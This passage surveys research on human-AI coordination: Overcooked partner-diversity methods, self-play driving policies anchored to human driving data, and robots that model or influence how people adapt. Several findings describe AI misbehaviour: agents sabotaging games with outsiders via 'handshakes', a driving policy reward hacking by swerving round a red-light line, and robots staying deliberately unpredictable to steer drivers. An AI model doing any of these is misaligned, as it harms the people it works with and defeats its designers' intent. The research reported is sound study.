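Fictitious Co-Play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues proposed in 2021, addresses differences in skill. It runs self-play several times from different random starting points and keeps each finished agent and two earlier, less skilled versions of it. A new agent then trains with partners drawn at random from this pool, which exposes it to the different conventions that develop in separate runs and the mistakes that earlier versions make.

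Every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play pool is still trying to maximise the game's score, but people may have other preferences. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, designed a kitchen where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup but the tomatoes are further away. All the partners in the pool learned to make only onion soup, so the agent trained with them did too. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and made it worthless.

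Yu and colleagues gave each simulated partner a hidden reward function, a randomly weighted sum of events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. They discarded partners that behaved too much alike and mixed the rest with partners that only tried to maximise the score. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, their agent scored 278, while Fictitious Co-Play and two related methods scored between 16 and 23.

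The team then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. In a free-play warm-up, participants clearly preferred the agent trained with biased partners. When they were asked to score as much as possible, the results depended on the kitchen. In one with several recipes and three pots, that agent averaged 383 points and the others between 317 and 324. In the tomato kitchen, it scored 340 with people who chose onions, against 344 for Fictitious Co-Play, so preparing for odd preferences lowered its score little when people didn't have them.

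Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, address a different weakness of these pools. Two partners can take different routes round a kitchen and still divide the work in the same way, so including both adds little. Their method, CoMeDi, looks for conventions that are incompatible. Each new agent learns to maximise

score with its own copies − α × score with the most compatible earlier agent

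where α sets how strongly the training favors incompatibility.

Agents can exploit this objective by sabotaging games with outsiders. A cook might put a plate in a strange place, where a copy of the same agent would pick it up. If the plate stays there, the cook treats its partner as an outsider and stops working. Sarkar and colleagues call this signal a handshake. To discourage handshakes, they added games that begin with a random mixture of moves by copies and outsiders, then continue with copies only. The agent earns its reward from the second part, so if it responds to a failed handshake with sabotage, it can ruin a game with its own copies.

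Twenty-five people played with CoMeDi. In Coordination Ring, it averaged 3.68 points, compared with 2.48 for a version without the mixed games and 2.08 for self-play. An expert human partner averaged 3.25, and CoMeDi's lead over the expert was only just significant (p = 0.045). One participant wrote that CoMeDi "adapted to my moves like he can see into the future". Others complained that the self-play agent and another baseline blocked their way or did nothing.

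The data don't fully support the idea that CoMeDi did better because it discovered the conventions people use. The first of its eight conventions, which came from ordinary self-play, was the closest match for 20 of the 25 participants. But nobody followed a single convention perfectly, and the plain self-play agent probably did badly because it couldn't cope when people departed from its own convention.

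Even training with a varied pool of partners may not produce an agent that adapts. Ni and colleagues argue that a single agent trained with every partner tends to settle on a compromise that works tolerably with each. They instead group similar partners, train a specialist for each group, and choose between the specialists during the game by predicting what the partner intends to do next. In Overcooked tests with only simulated partners, this matched or beat the single agent in six of seven kitchens when players could see everything.

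### Tests with people in 2026

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied simulated partners by penalising them for getting close to a situation that has come up in training, such as a cook standing at a particular spot. The partners still have to deliver soup, so they find another way to do it. The main agent trains half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners, without being told what they are avoiding.

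Blocking something essential, such as picking up a plate, would only produce useless partners. The probability of choosing a situation to block is therefore proportional to exp(−β × harm), where harm is the expected reward lost by blocking it. β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so harm has little effect on the choice at first, but the method gradually avoids the most damaging choices.

Kang and colleagues first paired each agent with a copy of itself, and then with agents from separate runs of the same method.

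| Kitchen | Self-play: copy / separate run | State blocking: copy / separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 257 / 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 / 499 | 500 / 493 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 333 / 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 193 / 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 246 / 168 |

The failure of self-play depends heavily on the kitchen. It almost disappears in Asymmetric Advantages and is nearly total in Forced Coordination.

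Forty people then played 35 one-minute games each, covering seven methods in all five kitchens, without being told which method they were playing with. State blocking had the highest average score in every kitchen (p < 0.001). It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team". The collision measure favors productive teams, because a pair that delivers more soup can collide more often and still have a lower rate. Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each kitchen, which a household robot's designers could not do for every home.

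In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) test agents in new kitchens as well as with new partners. They count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, almost all concerned only with new partners. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways to coordinate. In 2025, a method called cross-environment cooperation trained an agent in many kitchens using only self-play, and the agent worked with people it had never met.

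Zhang and colleagues trained an agent in varied kitchens with varied partners. The partners were early, middle and late versions of six agents trained by self-play in computer-generated kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it couldn't do well without anticipating its partner.

Each of the 73 participants played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, with one game of 200 time steps alongside an agent from each of six methods. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, including CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five agents had trained specifically for the kitchen in which they were tested. Participants rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

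The variety of kitchens and the prediction task probably contributed a good deal to this result. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores in tests between AIs. A more varied set of partners doesn't seem to explain the result. When Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each pool acted in the same situations, their own pool scored 0.30, slightly below Fictitious Co-Play at 0.31 and well below CoMeDi at 0.43. But this measure counts trivial differences as well as important ones, so it may understate the variety that matters.

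The two studies don't show which of the new methods works better with people. Zhang and colleagues did not test state blocking, and their participants played in only two kitchens.

### Do simulated partners predict results with people?

Researchers usually develop these methods using simulated partners, because tests with people are slow and expensive, but the method that works best with simulated partners may not work best with people. The table compares results with both kinds of partner for six of Kang and colleagues' methods. The middle column gives each method's average score with separately trained agents across the five kitchens, and the last column gives its average number of deliveries in one-minute games with people.

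| Method | Score with separately trained AI | Deliveries with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| Partners generated by a neural network | 153 | 1.4 |
| Partners who sometimes act at random | 126 | 2.6 |
| Population rewarded for varied behavior | 108 | 2.1 |

State blocking comes first in both columns, but the order of the other methods differs. Fictitious Co-Play is second with AI partners and only joint fourth with people. Training with partially random partners is fifth with AI partners and second with people, not far behind state blocking. It is still fifth with AI partners when Asymmetric Advantages, where self-play does unusually well, is excluded. Six methods are too few to establish a general pattern, but a researcher who relied on the results with AI partners would have rejected the method that came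 second with people.

Agreement between AIs can also hide a shared habit that people don't have. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, self-play agents that Kang and colleagues had trained separately worked together almost perfectly. In the same kitchen, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there while people filled the bottom one.

Human proxies are meant to close this gap, but they are based on very little data. Kang et al., Yu et al. and Zhang et al. all used proxies based on the recordings that Carroll et al. released in 2019. Zhang et al. trained their test proxies on only three to five recordings per kitchen. Yu et al. found that cloned models covered only a small part of the range of human play. When paired with these proxies, their agent did little or no better than the best alternative, but it did far better with the tomato script and better with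 people in the more complicated kitchens.

Proxy scores can also improve through better training rather than better ideas about people. When Yu and colleagues trained Fictitious Co-Play themselves, it scored about 161 with the proxy in Coordination Ring, compared with 107 for the best published result they had found for any method.

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) try to make simulated partners act more like people without recording people for training. They use Lunar Lander, with one player controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The simulated partner takes 80 to 110 milliseconds on average to process what it sees and another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, then has to wait before acting again. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt.

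Simmons and colleagues tested whether these limits produce human-like play by having 20 people land the craft alone. The people pressed the side thrusters about 0.9 times a second, compared with 1.6 times for the constrained agents and 6.1 times for ordinary agents. The constrained agents were closer to people than ordinary agents were on 15 of 22 measures. They were less realistic in other ways, such as how often they left the controls alone, and they varied less than people in how long they fired the main engine.

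Agents trained with these partners did about as well as agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play when both played with unfamiliar kinds of partner. No people have played with them yet, but Simmons and colleagues plan a study in which 100 people will play with each of four types of agent, partly to check whether the agents rank the same with human partners as with AI ones. In the tests with AI partners, all four types did worst with the constrained partners. If those are the most realistic, tests with ordinary AI partners may overestimate how well an agent will work with people.

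Tests with people have limits of their own. A one-minute game gives people little time to learn how their partner behaves, so the ranking could change over repeated encounters. Both players can also usually see the whole kitchen. When Ni and colleagues hid part of it, their simulated teams scored lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest moving to newer benchmarks such as OvercookedV2 (2025), which is more complex and gives players only partial information.

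The biggest difference between Overcooked and driving is how much harm a mistake does. Two cooks who collide lose only a moment, so a person can learn by trial and error that the AI always goes clockwise. A driver can't safely learn a self-driving car's conventions through collisions, which is one reason to anchor self-play for driving to recordings of people. Overcooked players also share a single score, whereas two drivers at a merge each want to go first. An agent could therefore become an excellent partner in Overcooked without ever dealing with someone who understands its plan and still won't give way.

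## How much human driving data does a self-taught driving policy need?

Self-play for driving puts one neural network in control of every vehicle in a simulated scene. The network, called a policy, takes in what a vehicle can observe (its own speed, its destination, nearby vehicles and the edges of the road) and outputs the vehicle's next action. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), up to 64 vehicles share a policy, and at first they move at random and crash often. The training algorithm adjusts how likely each action is according to whether it led to more or less reward than expected. Every vehicle then uses the updated policy.

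The reward can be simple, such as 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a policy could earn this reward by driving backwards or on the wrong side of the road. Driving this way need not cause collisions if every other vehicle is controlled by a copy of the same policy.

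The policy may also rush, because training algorithms usually discount later rewards. In Cornelisse and colleagues' training, a reward loses 1% of its value for each tenth of a second of delay. A reward of 1 for reaching the destination is therefore worth 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4 seconds. Few people would squeeze through a narrow gap to save 2.6 seconds, but doing so increases the policy's expected reward whenever the added risk is small.

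### Designing the reward by hand

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) ruled out much of this odd driving with a more detailed reward. The reward in GIGAFLOW, the simulator they built at Apple, has nine terms, covering reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, position and direction in the lane, forward progress, reversing, running red lights and time taken.

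The simulator gives each vehicle its own random weights on many of these terms. Some vehicles drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. The policy receives the weights of the vehicle it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to cope with drivers of unknown type. Up to 5% of vehicles occasionally fail to detect others, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a defensive driver that stays safe without anyone else's cooperation.

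The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation, which took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. One test blocked several highway lanes so that all the traffic had to merge into a single lane. Vehicles in the far lane merged only some of the time after about 3 million kilometres of training, but every vehicle got through reliably after 90 million. All the vehicles were copies of the policy, so they shared the same driving conventions.

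A single GIGAFLOW policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, although each of those systems specialised in one benchmark. In 44,097 scenes based on recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the collisions and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

In long simulations, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, but the traffic consisted entirely of copies of the policy that the researchers had set to put safety first. The result is therefore not comparable with the average for American drivers, who travel about 829,000 kilometres between crashes reported to the police.

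### Which traffic rules emerge without human data?

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach for use in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes, using randomised rewards similar to GIGAFLOW's. Their better policy had about a tenth as many parameters as GIGAFLOW's and learned from 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 for GIGAFLOW.

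On three sets of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, this policy scored between 17 and 29 out of 100, while GIGAFLOW scored between 92 and 99. The policy hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did, and lost points largely for breaking traffic rules, leaving its route and getting stuck.

Sisask and colleagues also built scenes on the Tartu map to check whether the policy followed particular rules.

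| Situation | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| 128 turns, starting in the wrong lane | Changed to the correct lane first in all but one |
| 63 meetings between a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line | Never collided, but the main-road vehicle gave way in 59% |
| 64 crosswalks with a pedestrian waiting | Stopped in 39% |
| The same crosswalks with the pedestrian walking across | Stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15% |

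The stop-line result is an example of a private convention. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the order of the vehicles changed in only one of the 63 scenes. The copies of the policy had some other way of deciding which vehicle went first, and it worked when they drove with each other. But a human driver on the main road would expect the vehicle on the side road to wait, so the same convention could cause a crash.

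Part of this failure comes from the reward, which had no penalty for crossing a stop line. The researchers left it out because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and they did not want the car to stop at every yield sign. In CARLA, the policy usually stopped at a stop sign only if another vehicle was coming. The researchers watched 117 violations. In 62% there was nobody to give way to, in 24% the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

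They also reviewed 110 red-light violations. In about 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training reward did not. In the rest, the policy exploited a flaw in the reward, which is known as reward hacking. The simulated stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around it. GIGAFLOW rarely ran red lights, even though its reward for them seems to have been very similar.

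Some cars got stuck facing oncoming traffic after pulling out to pass another vehicle. Each car and the vehicle coming toward it braked in time, but then neither made way for the other. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

Adding reward terms, such as a penalty for driving past a waiting pedestrian, could fix some of these problems. Yielding is harder to reward because the researchers have not found a general formula for whether a vehicle gave way at a stop line. Sisask and colleagues therefore suggest adding recordings of human driving, which contain examples of giving way that nobody has to define.

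### Adding an anchor

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data self-play needs. They kept the simple reward of 1 and −1 and trained in two stages.

They first used behavior cloning to train a network, the "anchor", on recorded human driving. The anchor copied only the expert human driver of the recording vehicle. The smallest datasets were 10 and 30 minutes long, and the 30-minute set consisted of 200 nine-second clips from Waymo's public recordings.

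They then froze the anchor and trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for diverging from it. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E_o[ D_KL( τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o) ) ]

- θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy's network.
- L_PPO is the ordinary self-play loss, from a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. Reducing it makes rewarding actions more likely.
- o is what a vehicle observes, and E_o is an average over the observations that come up while the policy is driving.
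- τ(·|o) and π_θ(·|o) are the probabilities that the anchor and the policy give to each possible action after observing o.
- D_KL is the KL divergence between them.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues used 0.075, and zero would give pure self-play.

For a single observation, the divergence is

D_KL = Σ τ(a|o) · log[ τ(a|o) / π_θ(a|o) ]

summed over all actions a. Suppose the anchor brakes with probability 0.9 and keeps going with probability 0.1 when another vehicle is about to cross. A policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.37. One that keeps going with probability 0.9 has a divergence of 1.76. The policy can still depart from the anchor if the reward for doing so is large enough.

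Averaging over the policy's own observations matters because the recordings cover very few situations. The anchor gives probabilities for any observation, so it can influence the policy in scenes missing from the recordings. The anchor does not have to drive well itself. When the 30-minute anchor controlled every vehicle, only 28% of vehicles reached their destination without a collision or leaving the road. For the policy trained with that anchor, the figure was 97%.

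### What 30 minutes of driving changed

The main test used 10,000 recorded scenes that were not used in training. The policy controlled one car, and everyone else repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it. The comparison included SMART, an imitation model that learns to predict recorded traffic.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
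|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

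Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play training cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made no clear difference to that figure. Thirty minutes was far too little to train a policy by imitation alone. Self-play supplied the rest of the experience, about 63 years of simulated driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor.

The other columns are less favorable. With the 30-minute anchor, the car left the road more often, and collisions that were not its fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. The total for all collisions and road departures was 3.3% without the anchor and 3.4% with it. Slower driving may explain the extra collisions, since a replayed vehicle will rear-end a car that drives more slowly than the person in the recording did.

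The anchored policy drove more like a person than the pure self-play policy. It took 6.4 seconds on average to reach its destination, compared with 3.8 for pure self-play. Its typical distance from the recorded driver's position fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the road and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres across it. In videos, it kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions.

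Its at-fault collisions were also less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each impact would change the car's speed. The average change fell from 2.10 to 1.78 metres per second and the maximum from 14.8 to 7.4. The share of collisions with a change above 15 miles an hour, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, which is about one crash because so few collisions remained.

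A public Waymo benchmark scores the realism of simulated driving by how closely its statistics match those of recorded driving. Pure self-play scored 0.680, the policy with the 30-minute anchor scored 0.725, and SMART scored 0.755. SMART caused more collisions than the anchored policy despite its higher score. A larger anchor dataset did not raise the anchored policy's score.

The 30-minute figure also leaves out some of the human data. Self-play started from up to 50,000 scenes recorded in about 125 hours of traffic, which supplied the roads and the vehicles' starting positions and destinations. When the researchers used only ten scenes with the same 30-minute anchor, at-fault collisions rose to 14%. Scene data is easier to collect than good demonstrations of driving, but it still has to be collected.

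The experiment doesn't show that human data works better than a carefully designed reward, because the pure self-play policy's reward had no terms for comfort or keeping to its lane. Some of the anchor's benefit may come from slowing the car down, which a hand-written penalty could also do.

### Hard scenes

Many recorded scenes require little interaction. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore picked the 200 scenes, such as merges and busy junctions, where the car's recorded path crossed other people's paths most often. They also ran these scenes with vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a vehicle's speed to keep a safe gap from the vehicle ahead.

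| Training | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, formula-driven traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Anchor from 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Anchor from 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Anchor from 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Imitation (SMART), 52 days | 2.7% | Not tested |

The anchor still helped in replayed traffic, but the policies trained with 30 minutes or 3 hours of data no longer had a meaningful lead over SMART. In formula-driven traffic, the 3-hour anchor was barely better than no anchor. The 30-hour anchor had the lowest rate in both columns, so hard interactions may need more human data than ordinary driving, but the differences are too small to be sure. Each policy drove the same 200 scenes ten times, which is weaker evidence than 2,000 different scenes would be.

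Two hundred short clips probably include few difficult merges. A policy can learn from them how fast people drive and how much room they leave, but little about who goes first when two drivers want the same gap. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest training more often on difficult scenes, or sometimes replacing the copies with the anchor so that the policy trains with more human-like partners.

### Does a better anchor help?

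*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had already anchored self-play to a much larger imitation model trained on recorded traffic. The anchor takes the whole scene as input, while the policy takes only what is near its own vehicle. On the realism benchmark, pure self-play scored 0.710, SPACeR 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766. (Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, since even pure self-play ranges from GIGAFLOW's 0.62 to 0.71 here.) SPACeR's policy was about 50 times smaller and about ten times faster than the imitation model, which makes it useful for simulating traffic.

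Chang and colleagues also tried a weak anchor that scored only 0.64, and the resulting policy still reached 0.73. This fits Cornelisse and colleagues' finding that a small dataset is enough for most of the gain in realism. The policy seems to get its human style of driving from the anchor and its skill from self-play.

The form of the penalty mattered more. Rewarding actions to which the anchor assigned high probability did not improve realism, but penalising the KL divergence did. Human driving varies, but a policy can collect the reward by always choosing the most common action.

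The two methods calculate the divergence in opposite directions. Suppose people make a manoeuvre once in 1,000 opportunities and the policy makes it once in ten. SPACeR averages over the policy's actions, which gives a divergence of 0.37. Cornelisse and colleagues average over the anchor's actions, which gives 0.10. SPACeR therefore penalises the policy more for doing things people almost never do, while the other method mainly penalises it for failing to do things people often do. Neither paper compares the two directions.

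The realism benchmark can penalize safe driving that differs from the recording. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a parking lot, and SPACeR's vehicle lost points for continuing safely along the road. If sensor errors make a recorded vehicle appear to hit something, the benchmark can also give a higher score to a simulated vehicle that reproduces the apparent collision.

### Traffic that cannot negotiate

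Replayed traffic is a poor test of merging because nobody in it can respond to the car. If the car replaces a driver who merged, the recording already contains a gap for it, as it did for the planner that took a pedestrian's place in the Zurich video. If the car tries to merge anywhere else, a real driver might brake, but a replayed one will drive straight into it.

A policy can also score well on a test because it trained under the same conditions. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly among replayed vehicles, which never react to other traffic. In replayed traffic, these policies had an at-fault collision rate of only 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than that of any anchored policy. When they drove among their own copies, the rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Their low rate in replayed traffic is therefore weak evidence that they would drive safely among people, who do react.

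Formula-driven vehicles follow a set path and change speed mainly in response to the vehicle ahead, so they cannot negotiate over a gap. In the GIGAFLOW tests, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blamed more than half of the 187 collisions on such vehicles, some of which had swerved into the car being tested.

*DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, shows how much the choice of simulated traffic affects scores. On one set of scenes from nuPlan, another benchmark, the path that the human driver actually took scored 93.5 out of 100 when everyone else replayed their recorded movements. The same path scored 80.3 when a formula controlled the other vehicles, a drop due entirely to the change in traffic.

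Xiaomi's team trained its driving policy mostly among replayed and formula-driven vehicles, without copying human drivers. Adding self-play helped only slightly on nuPlan. The team attributes this to the benchmark, where interacting more naturally with the formula-driven vehicles earns no reward. That is plausible, but the result would fit equally well if self-play adds little.

Even the best collision rates in these tests are far too high for a road vehicle. A rate of 0.7% in nine-second scenes means one at-fault collision about every 21 minutes of traffic. Some of those collisions may be artefacts of replay, such as a recorded vehicle cutting in too abruptly for anyone to avoid. GIGAFLOW's figure of 3 million kilometres between incidents can instead understate the risk, because the vehicles around it all drove the way it did.

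Most of these policies also receive a clean list of nearby vehicles and lanes instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to simulated camera views, but a car that drives from images can misjudge or miss another vehicle before it has to work out who goes first.

Companies are nevertheless starting to use self-play. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the company Plus, describes using it to train autonomous trucks for rare combinations of events, such as one driver hesitating on a ramp while another drifts out of lane. Xiaomi's team expected self-play to produce more natural interactions, so it put the self-play version of its policy on a small fleet and has driven it in real traffic. The team's report includes a video from a crowded city road but no figures on collisions, interventions or how other drivers responded.

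## What happens when people learn how the machine behaves?

A commuter who shares the road with a fleet of identical cars every day will learn when they brake, how much room they leave and whether they back off when challenged. Most of the human models described so far leave out this learning. They may distinguish several types of driver, but a modelled driver of a given type responds to the same manoeuvre in the same way on the hundredth encounter as on the first.

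Suppose that in the merge game the car has started to move over, and the driver thinks it will back off with probability r if they keep going. Yielding gives the driver 1. Going gives 3r − 10(1 − r), or 13r − 10, which is better than 1 once r is above 11/13, about 85%. The driver estimates r by counting, starting at 50%, as if they had already seen the car back off once and refuse once. After watching the car back off for four other drivers, they put r at 5/6, or 83%, and still yield. After a fifth, they put it at 6/7, or 86%, and go. The payoffs have not changed, but a planner with a fixed model will keep predicting that the driver will yield.

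### Switching to the robot's way

In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues modeled a person who may change how they work after seeing what a robot does. In their example, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. The robot can face the door, which gives its sensor a clear view of the exit, or face away from it. The person doesn't know about the sensor and may prefer the worse option. If the person and the robot try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

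The model assumes that people have limited memory. The person looks back over the last k steps, works out which way the robot is trying to turn the table, and then

P(switch to the robot's way) = α

P(keep to their own way) = 1 − α

The number α is the person's adaptability. It varies between people, and the robot has to estimate it with Bayes' rule. The planner considers five possible values of α. If they start out equally likely, the estimate changes as follows each time the person has to choose again:

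| What the person did | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Kept to their own way once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Kept to their own way twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
| Switched once | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

The robot starts by turning the table towards the better position. If the person seems adaptable, it carries on, and if they seem stubborn, it gives way so that the job gets done. The researchers call this mutual adaptation.

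The length of the memory, k, mattered. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a pilot study with 30 people in which k was 1. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept swapping directions, like two pedestrians sidestepping into each other. When a stubborn person went back to their own direction, that was also the direction the robot had just tried, so the robot classified them as adaptable. The researchers set k to 3 for the main studies.

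### How many people switched?

In the main study, 69 people did the table task online by clicking buttons and watching videos of the result. The researchers left out anyone who already preferred the robot's position. Of those who worked with the mutually adaptive robot, 57% ended up doing the task the robot's way, compared with 26% of those who worked with a robot that swapped roles with them to learn their preference (p = 0.036). People also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than one that never gave way, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and they were no more satisfied with it.

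Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, repeated the test with a physical robot arm. Each of 51 people used a joystick to tell the arm which of two bottles to pick up. Here the joystick didn't move the arm directly, so the robot could ignore the person. The researchers therefore penalized the planner 0.32 points for every step on which it seemed to disagree with the person. Reaching the better bottle earned 11 points and reaching the other earned 10, so the penalty for four steps of disagreement would outweigh the 1 extra point.

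By the last of three trials, 9 of the 16 people who used the adaptive robot were steering towards its bottle. Only 2 of 17 changed bottles when the robot followed their preference. People trusted the adaptive robot more than one that always went for its own bottle (p = 0.01), but not significantly more or less than the one that followed their preference. With groups this small, though, the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust.

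The model leaves out how people's willingness to adapt changes with experience. Nikolaidis and colleagues expected stubborn people to trust the robot more after it had given way to them, and so to follow it next time. In a study of 43 people who repeated the table task, trust did go up, but only 13% of those who had insisted on their own way the first time switched to the robot's way the second time. The people who had insisted the first time had also become more confident that their own way worked.

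In another study, 58 people did the table task and then met the robot in a hallway, where they and the robot had to choose different sides to pass each other. Of the people who had refused to give way in the table task, 79% refused again in the hallway. One said of the robot, HERB, "I knew from the table-turning task that HERB would eventually figure it out." These people had learned that the robot gives way if they wait. The robot started the hallway task with a fresh estimate of their adaptability, so it had no record of what they had learned.

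Of those who had switched in the table task, only half switched again in the hallway. Some said they were already on the correct side, because people should walk on the right. An estimate of someone's adaptability in one task is therefore a weak guide to how they will adapt in the next, particularly when a social convention favors one option. Nikolaidis (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, also models people who adapt to a robot without copying it.

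### Learning how a partner changes

Instead of specifying how people adapt, engineers can have the robot learn it. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, assume that a partner keeps one strategy throughout an encounter and may change it before the next, depending on what happened. Their method trains three neural networks:

1. An encoder takes the record of the last encounter and reduces it to eight numbers, which stand for the strategy the partner will use next.
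2. A decoder uses those numbers to predict what the robot will experience in the next encounter. The prediction errors train both networks, so nobody has to label the partner's strategies.
3. A policy chooses the robot's actions, given the eight numbers. It learns to maximise reward over many encounters, not just the current one.

If a robot's current actions affect its partner's next strategy, its policy can accept less reward now to steer the partner toward a strategy that suits the robot better later.

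Xie and colleagues tested this with two robot arms playing air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last made a block. A standard learning algorithm with no model of the striker blocked 44% of shots, and the new method blocked 91%. The blocker also got a bonus for blocks on the left. A version that considered only the current shot faced equal numbers of shots to the left, middle and right. The full version drew 41% of shots to the left, close to the maximum of 50% against a striker that never aims at the same place twice in a row.

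The evidence about people is much more limited. One expert player, who used the same aiming rule as the robot striker, took 40 shots against each of two blockers. A version of the new method that predicts the partner's next strategy without trying to influence it stopped 29 shots, and the standard algorithm stopped 18. The full version was too brittle to use with people, because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle and failed when a human shot was slightly off.

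### Does a robot's influence last?

The 2016 planner could slow drivers down by merging in front of them, but its tests didn't track how drivers behaved once they had got used to it. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people meet a car with a leader-follower planner 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and in a roundabout. The car's reward was highest when the driver went slowly and nobody crashed. Participants scored points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

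Forty-five people took part online, choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass. They passed the car more often in the last encounter than in the first (p < 0.001), except in the roundabout, where few had yielded to begin with. Ten others drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and got significantly further by the end in all three settings. They had already practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so they probably improved because they learned what the car would do and how to get round it, not because their driving skills got better.

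Sagheb and colleagues proposed making the robot less predictable. The most successful version in their simulations adds a term to its reward:

reward = ordinary reward + λ × entropy of the person's belief about the robot

The belief in question is whether the robot is trying to avoid a collision. The robot earns more when the person can't tell.

In the merge game, if the car always backs off, the driver's estimate of r, the chance that the car backs off, rises past 85% and the driver stops yielding. If the car refuses to back off a fifth of the time, the estimate settles at about 80%. Going is then worth 0.4 to the driver, less than yielding, so it's better to keep yielding. As long as drivers yield, the car rarely has to refuse, but a driver who isn't paying attention may fail to yield and crash.

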